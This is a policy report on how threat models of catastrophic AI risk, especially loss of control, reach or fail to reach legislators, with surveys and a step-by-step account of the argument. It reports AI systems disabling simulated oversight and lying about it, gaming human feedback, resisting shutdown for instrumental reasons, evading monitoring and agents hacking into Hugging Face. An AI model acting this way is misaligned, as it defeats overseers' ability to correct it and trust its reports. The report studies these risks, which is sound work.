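# Communicating catastrophic AI threat models to policymakers: why the reasoning behind risk estimates often fails to reach government

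## What is a threat model, and what does a risk estimate leave out?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that advanced AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and they have step-by-step accounts, called threat models, of how it could happen. Policymakers (the legislators, ministers, officials and advisers who shape government decisions) often receive only the conclusion, sometimes as a percentage. Someone who hears of "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" learns how worried the speaker is, but not the claims behind the figure about what AI systems will be able to do, who will misuse them or fail to restrain them, which safeguards will break down, and how this will lead to mass deaths or worse. Without those claims to examine one at a time, the listener can only decide whether to trust the speaker.

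### The basic terms

A threat model describes how a particular harm could happen, including who or what would cause it, by what route, and what would have to fail along the way. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) compares this to how NASA's risk modellers work. They look for mission failures plausible enough to deserve study or a remedy, without trying to prove that those failures will happen. A threat model can also be conditional, meaning that its author assumes certain claims about the future, such as that no single actor will dominate the world, and works out what could go wrong if they are true.

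The term "threat model" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity and still suggests an attacker. Because some AI risks involve no clear attacker, Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers "risk pathway modeling". The wording can matter in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a definition from one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, which says that threat modeling identifies how "threat actors" could use AI to cause a catastrophic outcome. Read literally, this definition excludes an AI system that does harm without anyone directing it.

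A risk estimate is a stated probability that a given harm will happen, usually by a given date. People in the field informally call their own probability of extinction or a comparable disaster their p(doom). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A percentage gives the probability, but it leaves the severity open unless the speaker names the harm precisely, and it omits how the harm would happen.

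Much of the confusion starts with severity. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale from which humanity could still recover; existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two by what governments can do. A catastrophe calls for the highest level of state response and is at first unmanageable, whereas an existential event threatens to overwhelm every state irreversibly. The primer criticizes the interchangeable use of the two terms, and academic definitions do conflict. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example of a catastrophe and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, while Bales uses "catastrophe" to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A 10 percent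 chance of catastrophe would therefore be a far graver claim in Bales's sense than in Chin's.

### The main threat models

Misuse is harm that people use AI to cause. In the biological version, a person or group wants to cause mass deaths but lacks the expertise, and an AI system supplies it by explaining procedures and troubleshooting laboratory problems. The attacker must still obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and public health defences must fail to contain the outbreak. The main dispute is over how much the AI helps. Bengio and colleagues report that o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, a skill people usually learn only through hands-on work. Other experts reply that a novice would still need equipment and regulated materials and would still have to carry out difficult procedures. Trials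 comparing people with and without AI help have not settled the question. Earlier trials found little or no effect, but a later one found that AI helped substantially on tasks used as proxies for acquiring a weapon.

A cyberattack also runs through stages. The attacker picks a target, finds a weakness in its software, writes code to exploit it, maintains access, and then steals data or causes damage. AI can help at several stages, and in November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion. An attack of this kind needs no laboratory and, as Chin notes, in theory no human. The threat model is weaker on how an intrusion becomes a catastrophe. Stolen data alone is not one, so the model needs an account of how the damage spreads from a network to a power grid, a supply chain or relations between states, which depends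 on the target. Defenders can also use the same skills to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the wishes of their developers or operators and people can no longer correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: systems capable enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In a slower variant, AI displaces human labour until people can no longer support themselves or direct their own affairs, without any single system rebelling. Bales describes a polycrisis that also requires no rebellion. Disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment and new weapons each do limited harm, but they aggravate one another until the combined harm is catastrophic.

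A much faster variant begins inside the AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems take over more of the research that produces AI. This amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds better systems that enlarge the workforce again. Years of progress could then fit into months, and the result could be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper with, among others, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

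Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on the returns to research effort, written r. If r is below 1, new advances become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. At exactly 1 the pace holds steady, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But something else may well slow it, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, or training runs that take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

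As people withdraw from the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice faults, and this weaker oversight could lead to loss of control. A system with unintended goals could corrupt the development of its successors or escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The loss-of-control argument, step by step

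The argument exists in many versions, but most of them rest on five steps.

1. Developers train AI systems; they do not program them line by line. A model learns from examples, and whenever it makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections inside it. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down in advance, and developers cannot fully predict it.

2. Training may instil goals that nobody intended. Sometimes the developer rewards an imperfect stand-in for the real aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. Sometimes the model draws the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

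3. A capable system with such goals has reason to resist correction. More resources, and continued operation, help with almost any goal. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) stresses that it requires no wish to dominate anyone. A system that manages a supply chain will simply do the job better if it keeps its options open, and it cannot do the job at all once someone has switched it off.

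4. Companies deploy the system widely because they compete. Early adoption promises a lasting advantage, and safeguards such as narrow permissions cost time and money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the point to states, which risk losing influence to rivals if they do not put power first.

5. People cannot regain control. By now the system can evade monitoring, copy itself to other computers or act through infrastructure on which people depend, so that stopping it is extremely costly or impossible.

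Each step depends on the ones before it, so a flaw in any step weakens the whole argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's well-known version has six premises, and adds at the end that the loss of control extends to all of humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe. In debate, people often shorten the argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes one pessimistic chain to 12 speakers. That chain starts with AI systems that are already vastly capable and already have the wrong goals, so someone who hears only that version misses the first, second and fourth steps.

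Philosophers who have published detailed objections most often reject the third step. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad notes that money is useful for many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. The argument needs the much stronger claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds no argument that establishes this. In his view, the known examples of misdirected goals fall far short of it, and many come from very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person a tumour to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused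 for the right moral reasons.

That last exchange is weak evidence, since a model's answer in conversation doesn't show how a more capable model would act. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. But the researchers had told those models to reach their goal "at all costs", so the tests do not measure how often a system would behave this way without that instruction. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a further objection, that a system would not try to disempower humanity if it expected to lose more than it gained by trying. This objection is weaker for more capable systems, because they are less likely to fail.

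Some other sceptics expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities. Others reject the fifth step because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Disagreement remains wide, but a policymaker who knows the steps can at least find out where an adviser disagrees with the argument and what evidence would change the adviser's mind.

### Which measures fit which threat model

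Suppose two advisers each tell a minister that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent, but one is thinking of an engineered pandemic and the other of AI systems that escape control. The first would fund disease surveillance and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. The second would ask for access to AI companies' internal research and the means to slow it down. The minister cannot tell from the number which bill to draft. The measures below come from Bengio and colleagues, Chan and colleagues, and Chin.

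| Threat model | Where the chain can break | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | Before the attacker has expertise or materials; after release | Limits on access to risky tools; training data without pathogen information; DNA screening; surveillance, vaccines and antivirals |
| Cyberattack | At the AI model; at the target | Blocked accounts and filters for malicious requests; faster discovery and repair of software flaws; plans to limit damage |
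| Loss of control | Before and during deployment | Tests for deceptive or oversight-evading behaviour; narrow permissions; close monitoring |
| AI that speeds up its own development | Inside the company, before any release | Reporting on how far AI has automated research; independent checks; ways to slow or constrain development |
| Gradual loss of control | After deployment | Careful integration of AI into society; support for people who lose their livelihoods |

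Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, help against several of these threats. Many other measures do not carry over from one threat to another. Requiring DNA suppliers to check their customers, for example, does not stop an AI agent from copying itself to another server. Even within a single threat model, the obvious remedy may not work. Filters on a company's chatbot do not cover specialised biological tools that anyone can download, and one survey that Bengio and colleagues cite found safeguards of any kind on only 3 percent of 375 such tools. In cybersecurity, a broad ban on risky requests can backfire because defenders need to ask many of the same questions as attackers.

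The right time to intervene also differs between threat models. For a sudden loss of control, Chin places most measures before the dangerous system exists, including a halt to development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. For a gradual loss of control, early intervention is hard to justify because most people want the capability that causes it. When AI speeds up its own development, the signs appear first inside the companies. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify what companies must report. On this account, a government that waits for a public release before testing would start too late.

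Threat models also leave things out, some more than others. Bengio and colleagues list the lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control. Chin observes that arguments for a sudden takeover typically present disaster as the default result of building a superintelligence, without explaining how it would physically happen. The pathway Chin charts for this case comes from a work of fiction. An official who asks for the steps behind a risk estimate can therefore expect a fairly full answer about pathogens, but a less detailed one about loss of control, which many of the most worried researchers consider the gravest danger.

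## What do policymakers know and believe about catastrophic AI risk?

There is little evidence about what policymakers know and believe about catastrophic AI risk, and much of it comes from organisations that want them to worry more. It often doesn't separate whether policymakers have heard that AI could cause a catastrophe from whether they can explain how, or whether they believe it. For example, a minister may accept the claim because famous scientists signed a statement, without knowing any of the argument, while a sceptical adviser may be able to explain every step of the loss-of-control argument and still reject one of them.

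Advocates who track policymakers' views on AI risk can overlook whether policymakers are able to say how a catastrophe would happen. Two proposed scales leave this out. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French Center for AI Safety, a think tank, describes four stages. Policymakers first learn that serious people see a big problem, then become convinced, then push for safety, and finally do so even at some personal sacrifice. A reader of the essay proposed a finer scale with eight stages, from "clueless" to "champion".

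### Legislators and local officials

The most detailed account of conversations with legislators comes from ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings García Martínez held as ControlAI's policy adviser between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. She briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share were members of the House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

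She judged that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used a chatbot for a small task, such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but these offices rarely have anyone with time to research AI. An MP typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy with constituency work, and some members of the Lords have none. Even so, one in three of the lawmakers she met agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly by endorsing a statement that human extinction from AI is a real concern and that there should be rules for the most powerful systems. People had told her at the outset that no lawmaker would put their name to this.

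The familiarity figure is García Martínez's impression, since she did not test anyone, and it concerns AI in general rather than any threat model. The support figure is firmer. She treats it as her best signal because parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time. But it covers only people who agreed to a briefing, some of whom she had approached because they were already interested in AI. About 25 of them were MPs, out of 650 in the House. The people she briefed heard only one side of the argument, and nobody checked afterwards whether the supporters could repeat it. She recommends short, memorable points because lawmakers who cannot recall an argument will be reluctant to speak about it. She also encountered misunderstandings in the meetings, such as the belief that an AI system must be conscious to scheme.

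Local officials have been surveyed with better sampling, though the results are now old. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey waves of elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships. CivicPulse, a non-profit that polls officials for researchers, drew random samples and obtained 524 complete responses in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two waves, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent.

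Hatz and colleagues asked officials about 17 effects of AI, but not about loss of control over it, so the survey does not show what they thought of catastrophic AI risk. The closest effect was great-power war, which 56 percent expected AI to make more likely, while about a quarter answered "don't know". The officials worried more about surveillance (83 percent) and misinformation (69 percent). Just over half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, yet a clear majority favoured regulating it. Support for a policy, such as a legislator's signature on a call for regulation, is therefore weak evidence that the supporter knows the argument behind it.

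Evidence of what members of the US Congress know and believe comes mainly from their public statements. On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable on AI with company executives, academics and think-tank staff. Anthropic had recently announced Mythos, a model released only to selected customers because of the model's hacking abilities. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a press report reposted by Representative Dave Min's office, describes a wide range of concerns among the members. One worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, another about AI-generated pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and a third about military AI that might refuse a lethal order on moral grounds. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set guardrails. Eric Burlison, a Missouri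 Republican, praised one company's automated factories and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Crane had clearly heard the claim, but we can't tell from his question whether he believed it or knew the reasoning behind it. Atkinson's answer, at least as reported, also gave a conclusion about the risk without the reasoning behind it.

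Other members of Congress can state part of the reasoning. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, who asked at another House hearing whether any state that lost control of its own AI system, including the United States, might give rise to an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. Her question covers how the threat could arise and what would follow, but not why the system would act against its makers.

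Two counts suggest that only a small minority of members of Congress speak seriously in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. *What Washington Says About AGI* found about 20 members whose public statements take AGI seriously. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* puts the number who have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control at 40, about 7 percent of Congress. The lower count is rough, because one AI model searched for the statements and another scored them, and the post describes such summaries as subjective and noisy. It also includes Representatives Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, although the only danger they discuss is losing an AI race to China. A legislator who believes that very powerful AI is coming may conclude that the country should build it faster. Both counts may also miss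 members who know or believe more than they say in public.

### National security specialists

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a very different group. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026 with advice from the Forecasting Research Institute. The work had support from the Future of Life Institute, which also hosts a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

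The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and participants' suggestions, and offered each $150. The 111 who completed the survey included former under secretaries, retired generals, and academic and technical experts. About 87 percent serve or have served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience, and 17 percent of that group had worked in or for Congress. More than 93 percent of all respondents had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

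| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AI match human knowledge and intelligence in all domains? | Median 2032; 80 percent of respondents expect it by 2035 |
| When will AI significantly surpass humans in all domains? | Median 2038; 20 respondents said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33 percent; the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent |
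| How likely is an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26 percent of respondents said at least 10 percent |
| How likely is AI-driven extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1 percent |
| What probability of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of AI leadership? | Below 1 percent: 35 percent of respondents; 5 percent or more: 26 percent; too uncertain to say: 24 percent |

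These specialists have clearly heard the claim, and many give it some credence, but it is harder to tell what they expect to happen. The median respondent saw a one-in-three chance that AI would escape human control within ten years, yet most put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050, a longer period, below 10 percent. Some may have pictured the loss of control as a limited incident or a slow drift. When respondents ranked threats to national security, 72 percent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, and 39 percent included humans gradually ceding agency to AI. In written comments, some worried about people losing skills and about AI quietly removing backup arrangements.

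*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, complicates this reading because it describes the scenario as AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". If respondents understood the scenario this way, many either expect a permanent loss of control that kills fewer than 10 million people or gave inconsistent answers. A follow-up question about how control would be lost and what would happen next could have shown which.

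The survey's most prominent finding is that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable, but this counts only the 56 people who gave a concrete answer to both underlying questions. Of these, 45 percent placed the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent in the same range and 39 percent in a lower one. The 61 percent is about 34 people, or three in ten of everyone who took part. The people who declined to name a limit may think quite differently from those who did.

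Some of the survey's figures changed when the institute's own staff and guests repeated them. The press release said that 33 percent of respondents expected a loss of control within ten years, but in the full report 33 percent is the median probability respondents gave. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the launch event, where Tkeshelashvili called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control. In fact they were deeply divided, with the middle half of their estimates running from 15 to 75 percent. Another speaker said that 70 percent of those who answered the questions on biological weapons thought AI already meaningfully raises the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary page for *AI and the Future of National Security* gives that figure as 33 percent,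 with another 37 percent expecting it to become true within two to three years. A policymaker who heard only the launch event would have thought respondents were more alarmed and more united than they were.

The written answers offer some evidence of respondents' reasoning, though they were optional. The researchers used language models to help find themes, then read the full text themselves. They found near-universal agreement that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. One respondent wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many also thought that officials lack the technical knowledge to check what AI companies tell them. These specialists inside the system describe their colleagues much as García Martínez describes British legislators, though both accounts are opinion. Others disagreed about the danger itself. One complained that leaders had focused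 too much on risk and so held back innovation. Several rejected AGI as a basis for policy, arguing that companies define the term to attract investment.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue. They also note that respondents' dates for AGI are close to those of professional forecasters, which they take as a sign that different groups can see the same leap in capability. But people who work on AI policy read the published forecasts, so the agreement may simply reflect what they have read rather than a separate judgement.

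### Counting words in submissions to the United Nations

The lowest figure for awareness comes from written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The French Center for AI Safety searched all 1,534 submissions for key terms, and its head reports the results in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. "Cyber" appeared in 518 submissions, or 34 percent. Only 32 discussed biological risk, 15 mentioned "superintelligence", and one contained "takeover".

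The search matched exact strings of letters, so a submission could warn that AI would disempower humanity and still not count as a mention of takeover. One reader had an AI model check each submission for meaning and found 108, or 7 percent, that raised loss of control, catastrophic misalignment or something similar. The African Union, for instance, had warned that AI could itself be the "bad actor" and use deception to avoid being shut down. The essay's author then used an AI model to help recheck 64 submissions that an earlier analysis had tagged as concerned with AI pursuing its own goals. About nine of them described existential outcomes such as extinction or human disempowerment. The count is therefore 1, about 9 or 108 out of 1,534, depending on the method and the definition. The two higher counts depend on an AI model's reading, but the word search misses too much to measure awareness.

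The count also mostly shows how organisations choose to write to governments, rather than what policymakers believe. According to the Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, civil society accounted for the largest share of submissions, and more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. Some public bodies did take part, including South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which warned that regulation after the fact may no longer work once AI passes a certain level of capability or deployment.

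The questions shaped those choices. One, reproduced in a joint submission by CCG, an Indian research centre, and GNI, a digital-rights coalition (CCG and GNI, 2026), was what would make the first Dialogue a success, with answers limited to 300 words. Another, in the OECD's submission (OECD, 2026), was which of the General Assembly's set themes deserved urgent action. Neither called for an explanation of how AI could cause mass deaths. Some organisations also leave out risks for tactical reasons. The essay describes about ten that sent a joint text to an international consultation without naming a single risk, although most of them had publicly called for "red lines" on AI. They feared that officials who disagreed with one risk would dismiss the whole letter.

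The essay also makes the larger claim that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. This estimate comes from someone who spent two years discussing the risk with policymakers and who declares an interest, since their think tank does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends. The estimate may be right, but the UN submissions do not support it.

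### Why the sources differ

Set side by side, the sources mostly answer different questions.

| Evidence | Have they heard the claim? | Can they explain it? | Do they believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK parliamentarians, García Martínez | Her impression of their familiarity with AI | No measure | Public support after a briefing |
| Local US officials, Hatz and colleagues | Whether they felt informed enough to decide about AI | No measure | Expected effects, but not loss of control |
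| House roundtable, Office of Rep. Dave Min | Members' own remarks | Fragments | No measure |
| National security specialists, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Nearly all had worked with AI policy | Optional written answers | Stated probabilities |
| UN submissions, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* | Words that mostly non-government writers used | No measure | No measure |

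There is almost no evidence on whether policymakers can explain how AI might cause a catastrophe. Researchers and advocates who complain that policymakers get the conclusion without the reasoning are relying on impressions from meetings. This would not be hard to test directly. An interviewer could ask legislators to describe how people might lose control of an AI system and how that would lead to mass deaths, then note which steps they leave out and which they reject.

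Much of the remaining contrast between the two groups comes from their jobs. An MP with four staffers has to cover housing, hospitals and defence, and may encounter AI mainly as a writing aid. Most of the American specialists identify, analyse or plan for AI's risks and opportunities as part of their work. The two groups are therefore unlikely to know equally much about AI, and figures from one should not be used to describe the other. People with no interest in AI could also decline García Martínez's invitation or leave the institute's survey unfinished, so both samples probably overrepresent people who are curious or concerned about AI.

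The findings also depend on when the evidence was collected. García Martínez finished her briefings almost a year before the House roundtable and before Mythos. The institute opened its survey just after Anthropic announced that model and closed it just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili has said she is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the survey's results. By September, members of both parties were floating proposals amid growing concern about loss of control, as LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Views can change quickly, as in the surveys of local officials, where support for regulation rose 18 points in a single year. But only Hatz and colleagues put the same questions to comparable samples at two times, and their second wave was in 2023.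 It is still unknown how far the events of 2026 changed what legislators believe, or whether they only made more legislators willing to say what they already believed.

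## Where does the reasoning get lost between researchers and lawmakers?

A threat model usually passes through several people before a legislator hears it. A researcher works it out and writes some of it down, an advocate shortens it for a meeting, and a staff member shortens it again for the legislator, who may then have to explain it to constituents in a sentence or two. Steps in the reasoning can be lost each time, and some are never passed on because nobody has published them.

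### What companies and researchers put in writing

An official who wants to know how advanced AI could cause a disaster might start with the companies that build it. Twelve of them have published safety frameworks describing how they identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. Lawmakers have begun to rely on these frameworks. California requires large developers to publish one, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give theirs to the EU's AI Office.

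*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, scores all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Only Meta and xAI set out concrete scenarios or causal pathways. Meta, for instance, describes an AI system that breaks into a fully patched corporate network and carries out every stage of a ransom attack by itself. xAI divides the design of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps. No company gives a probability or severity for its scenarios, so an official cannot tell which ones the company considers most likely or most harmful.

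The frameworks are especially thin on loss of control, where the median score for countermeasures was 6 percent. Google DeepMind does not state how much risk from misaligned models it would accept, because it regards its thresholds for that risk as "exploratory and intended for illustration only". Cohere leaves out AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it says studies of them often lack "clear theoretical threat models". Cohere has a point about the studies, but a company that waits for others to write the threat models does not add to the published reasoning about these risks.

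These scores measure only what the frameworks contain. Some companies may have fuller risk models in internal documents, and they have good reason to withhold details of a weapons pathway that could help an attacker. The assessment also predates the version of Anthropic's policy released in February 2026.

The reasoning does not reach all AI researchers either. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, most of them academics. A third had never heard of the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests) or knew only its name. The same was true of 58 percent for scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and 63 percent for instrumental convergence, the idea behind the third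 step of the loss-of-control argument. Field's abstract wrongly gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results, 21 percent is the share who knew it fairly well or well.

People can know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many were also unfamiliar with standard machine learning terms. About 41 percent had never heard of Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, or knew only the name.

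Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to believe that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI system. However, the correlation was only −0.30, so familiarity accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in that belief. The correlation could also arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. The sample included ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and only about one in ten of the people Field emailed responded.

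Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect. But some participants clearly objected in their comments. One rejected a forecast of rapid AI progress because they thought nobody can use past trends to predict the future, so a clearer explanation of instrumental convergence would not change their mind.

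### What advocates leave out

In May and June 2023, an advocate from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus (the advocate's pseudonym) and hath, discusses those meetings. Before the meetings, Orpheus consulted 10 to 20 AI governance specialists, the vast majority of whom had never talked to a congressional staffer about anything.

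In the meetings, Orpheus spoke of global security risks from advanced AI. Loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI appeared in a longer list of threats but were rarely the main point. Staff could have left worried about AI without hearing how people might lose control of it. Orpheus describes a professional culture in Washington that discouraged advocates from saying directly what they believed, partly out of a reasonable fear of losing influence. Many people who said they were interested in AI policy also did not understand the basics of the threat models, so they could not have passed them on.

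The caution may have been unnecessary. Orpheus had expected staff to laugh at the idea of extinction, but most were open to it. Some said they were already worried about AI systems like Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. Looking back, Orpheus would have emphasised loss of control more. In a later comment on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus adds that advocates should explain how AI could automate AI research, and that people are now more willing to hear about it. This is one person's recollection, and Orpheus did not test a blunter message on a comparable group of offices.

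ControlAI did keep the word "extinction" in its campaign statement. García Martínez (2026) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 more than 100 UK parliamentarians had signed the statement and she had given 140 introductory briefings.

Yet the statement doesn't explain how a superintelligent system would come to threaten anyone. It cites the Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives who have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and adds that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Her briefings may well have covered the missing steps, but a colleague who reads only the statement won't learn the reasons for these fears.

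Advocates have a practical reason to leave so much out, since legislators who support a campaign have to defend it in their own words. García Martínez recommends lines such as "AI is grown, not built" and the point that companies are now developing agents as well as tools. A legislator who remembers both can explain why developers do not fully understand their systems and why those systems increasingly act on their own. But a constituent is also likely to ask why such a system would turn against people and why nobody could switch it off, and neither line answers those questions.

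### What fits into a legislative office

Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who usually rank below an office's legislative director and chief of staff. For a threat model to reach the member of Congress, a junior employee has to understand it after one meeting and then persuade busier colleagues that it deserves attention. Orpheus describes the typical staffer as having 100 priorities, one of which was AI, and no time to learn about it. Only about a tenth of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or taking a leading role in someone else's bill.

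These offices wanted something they could use, and many staffers asked Orpheus for a draft bill. Orpheus had helped write a paper of more than 20 pages on AI accountability, and halfway through the trip began bringing a one-page summary to meetings. In Britain, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez's explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now mentions possible actions earlier. That makes sense for a campaigner, but her briefings last about 45 minutes, so time spent on remedies leaves less for the argument.

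Advocates also compete with companies for attention. García Martínez quotes another advocate's count of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. Those lobbyists presumably also work on tax, competition and other issues, so the count overstates how many lobby on AI. The same advocate estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate.

Hiring scientists into lawmakers' offices could reduce the loss. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) describes her year advising Senator Mark Kelly in 2023 and 2024. A machine-learning researcher who had worked on NASA's Mars rovers, she came through a fellowship programme that places scientists in government. She found Congress "hungry for technical expertise", with about 90 openings for congressional fellows and only 36 people to fill them. She advises researchers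 to write a single page and, ideally, deliver it in person.

Wagstaff analysed AI bills, but she also worked on space and aviation legislation, met constituents and companies, and trained staff to use AI. Her main example of lawmaking is a bill to teach consumers about AI. When she sought support for it, one office asked whether the bill could cost nothing. Senators introduced it in July 2024, and it returned in May 2025 merged with another bill, without its national strategy or any funding. If a public information campaign can lose this much in the Senate, a long argument about the future behaviour of AI systems is unlikely to get through intact.

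An AI scientist on the staff may also never deal with catastrophic risk. In *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate*, Booth summarises her work for the Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, which she joined through the same fellowship. She discusses mortgages, credit and consumer protection, including a 1974 law that already restricts the use of opaque AI models in lending because it obliges lenders to explain why they refuse a loan. Her summary doesn't mention catastrophic risk, which is unsurprising because a committee's adviser works on what the committee oversees. An office with an AI expert may therefore still have nobody who can check a claim about loss of control.

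Some researchers and advocates now brief legislators directly. ControlAI reports that it has briefed more than 100 members of the US Congress and their staff since mid-2025. LaCasse reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a closed-door briefing for members of both parties with Geoffrey Hinton and two other AI risk specialists. A direct meeting means the argument is retold fewer times before it reaches legislators, but they still have to pass it on, and many say little about AI. *What Washington Says About AGI*, which used an AI-assisted search, found no substantial statements on the subject from 151 members of Congress.

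### What the listener fills in

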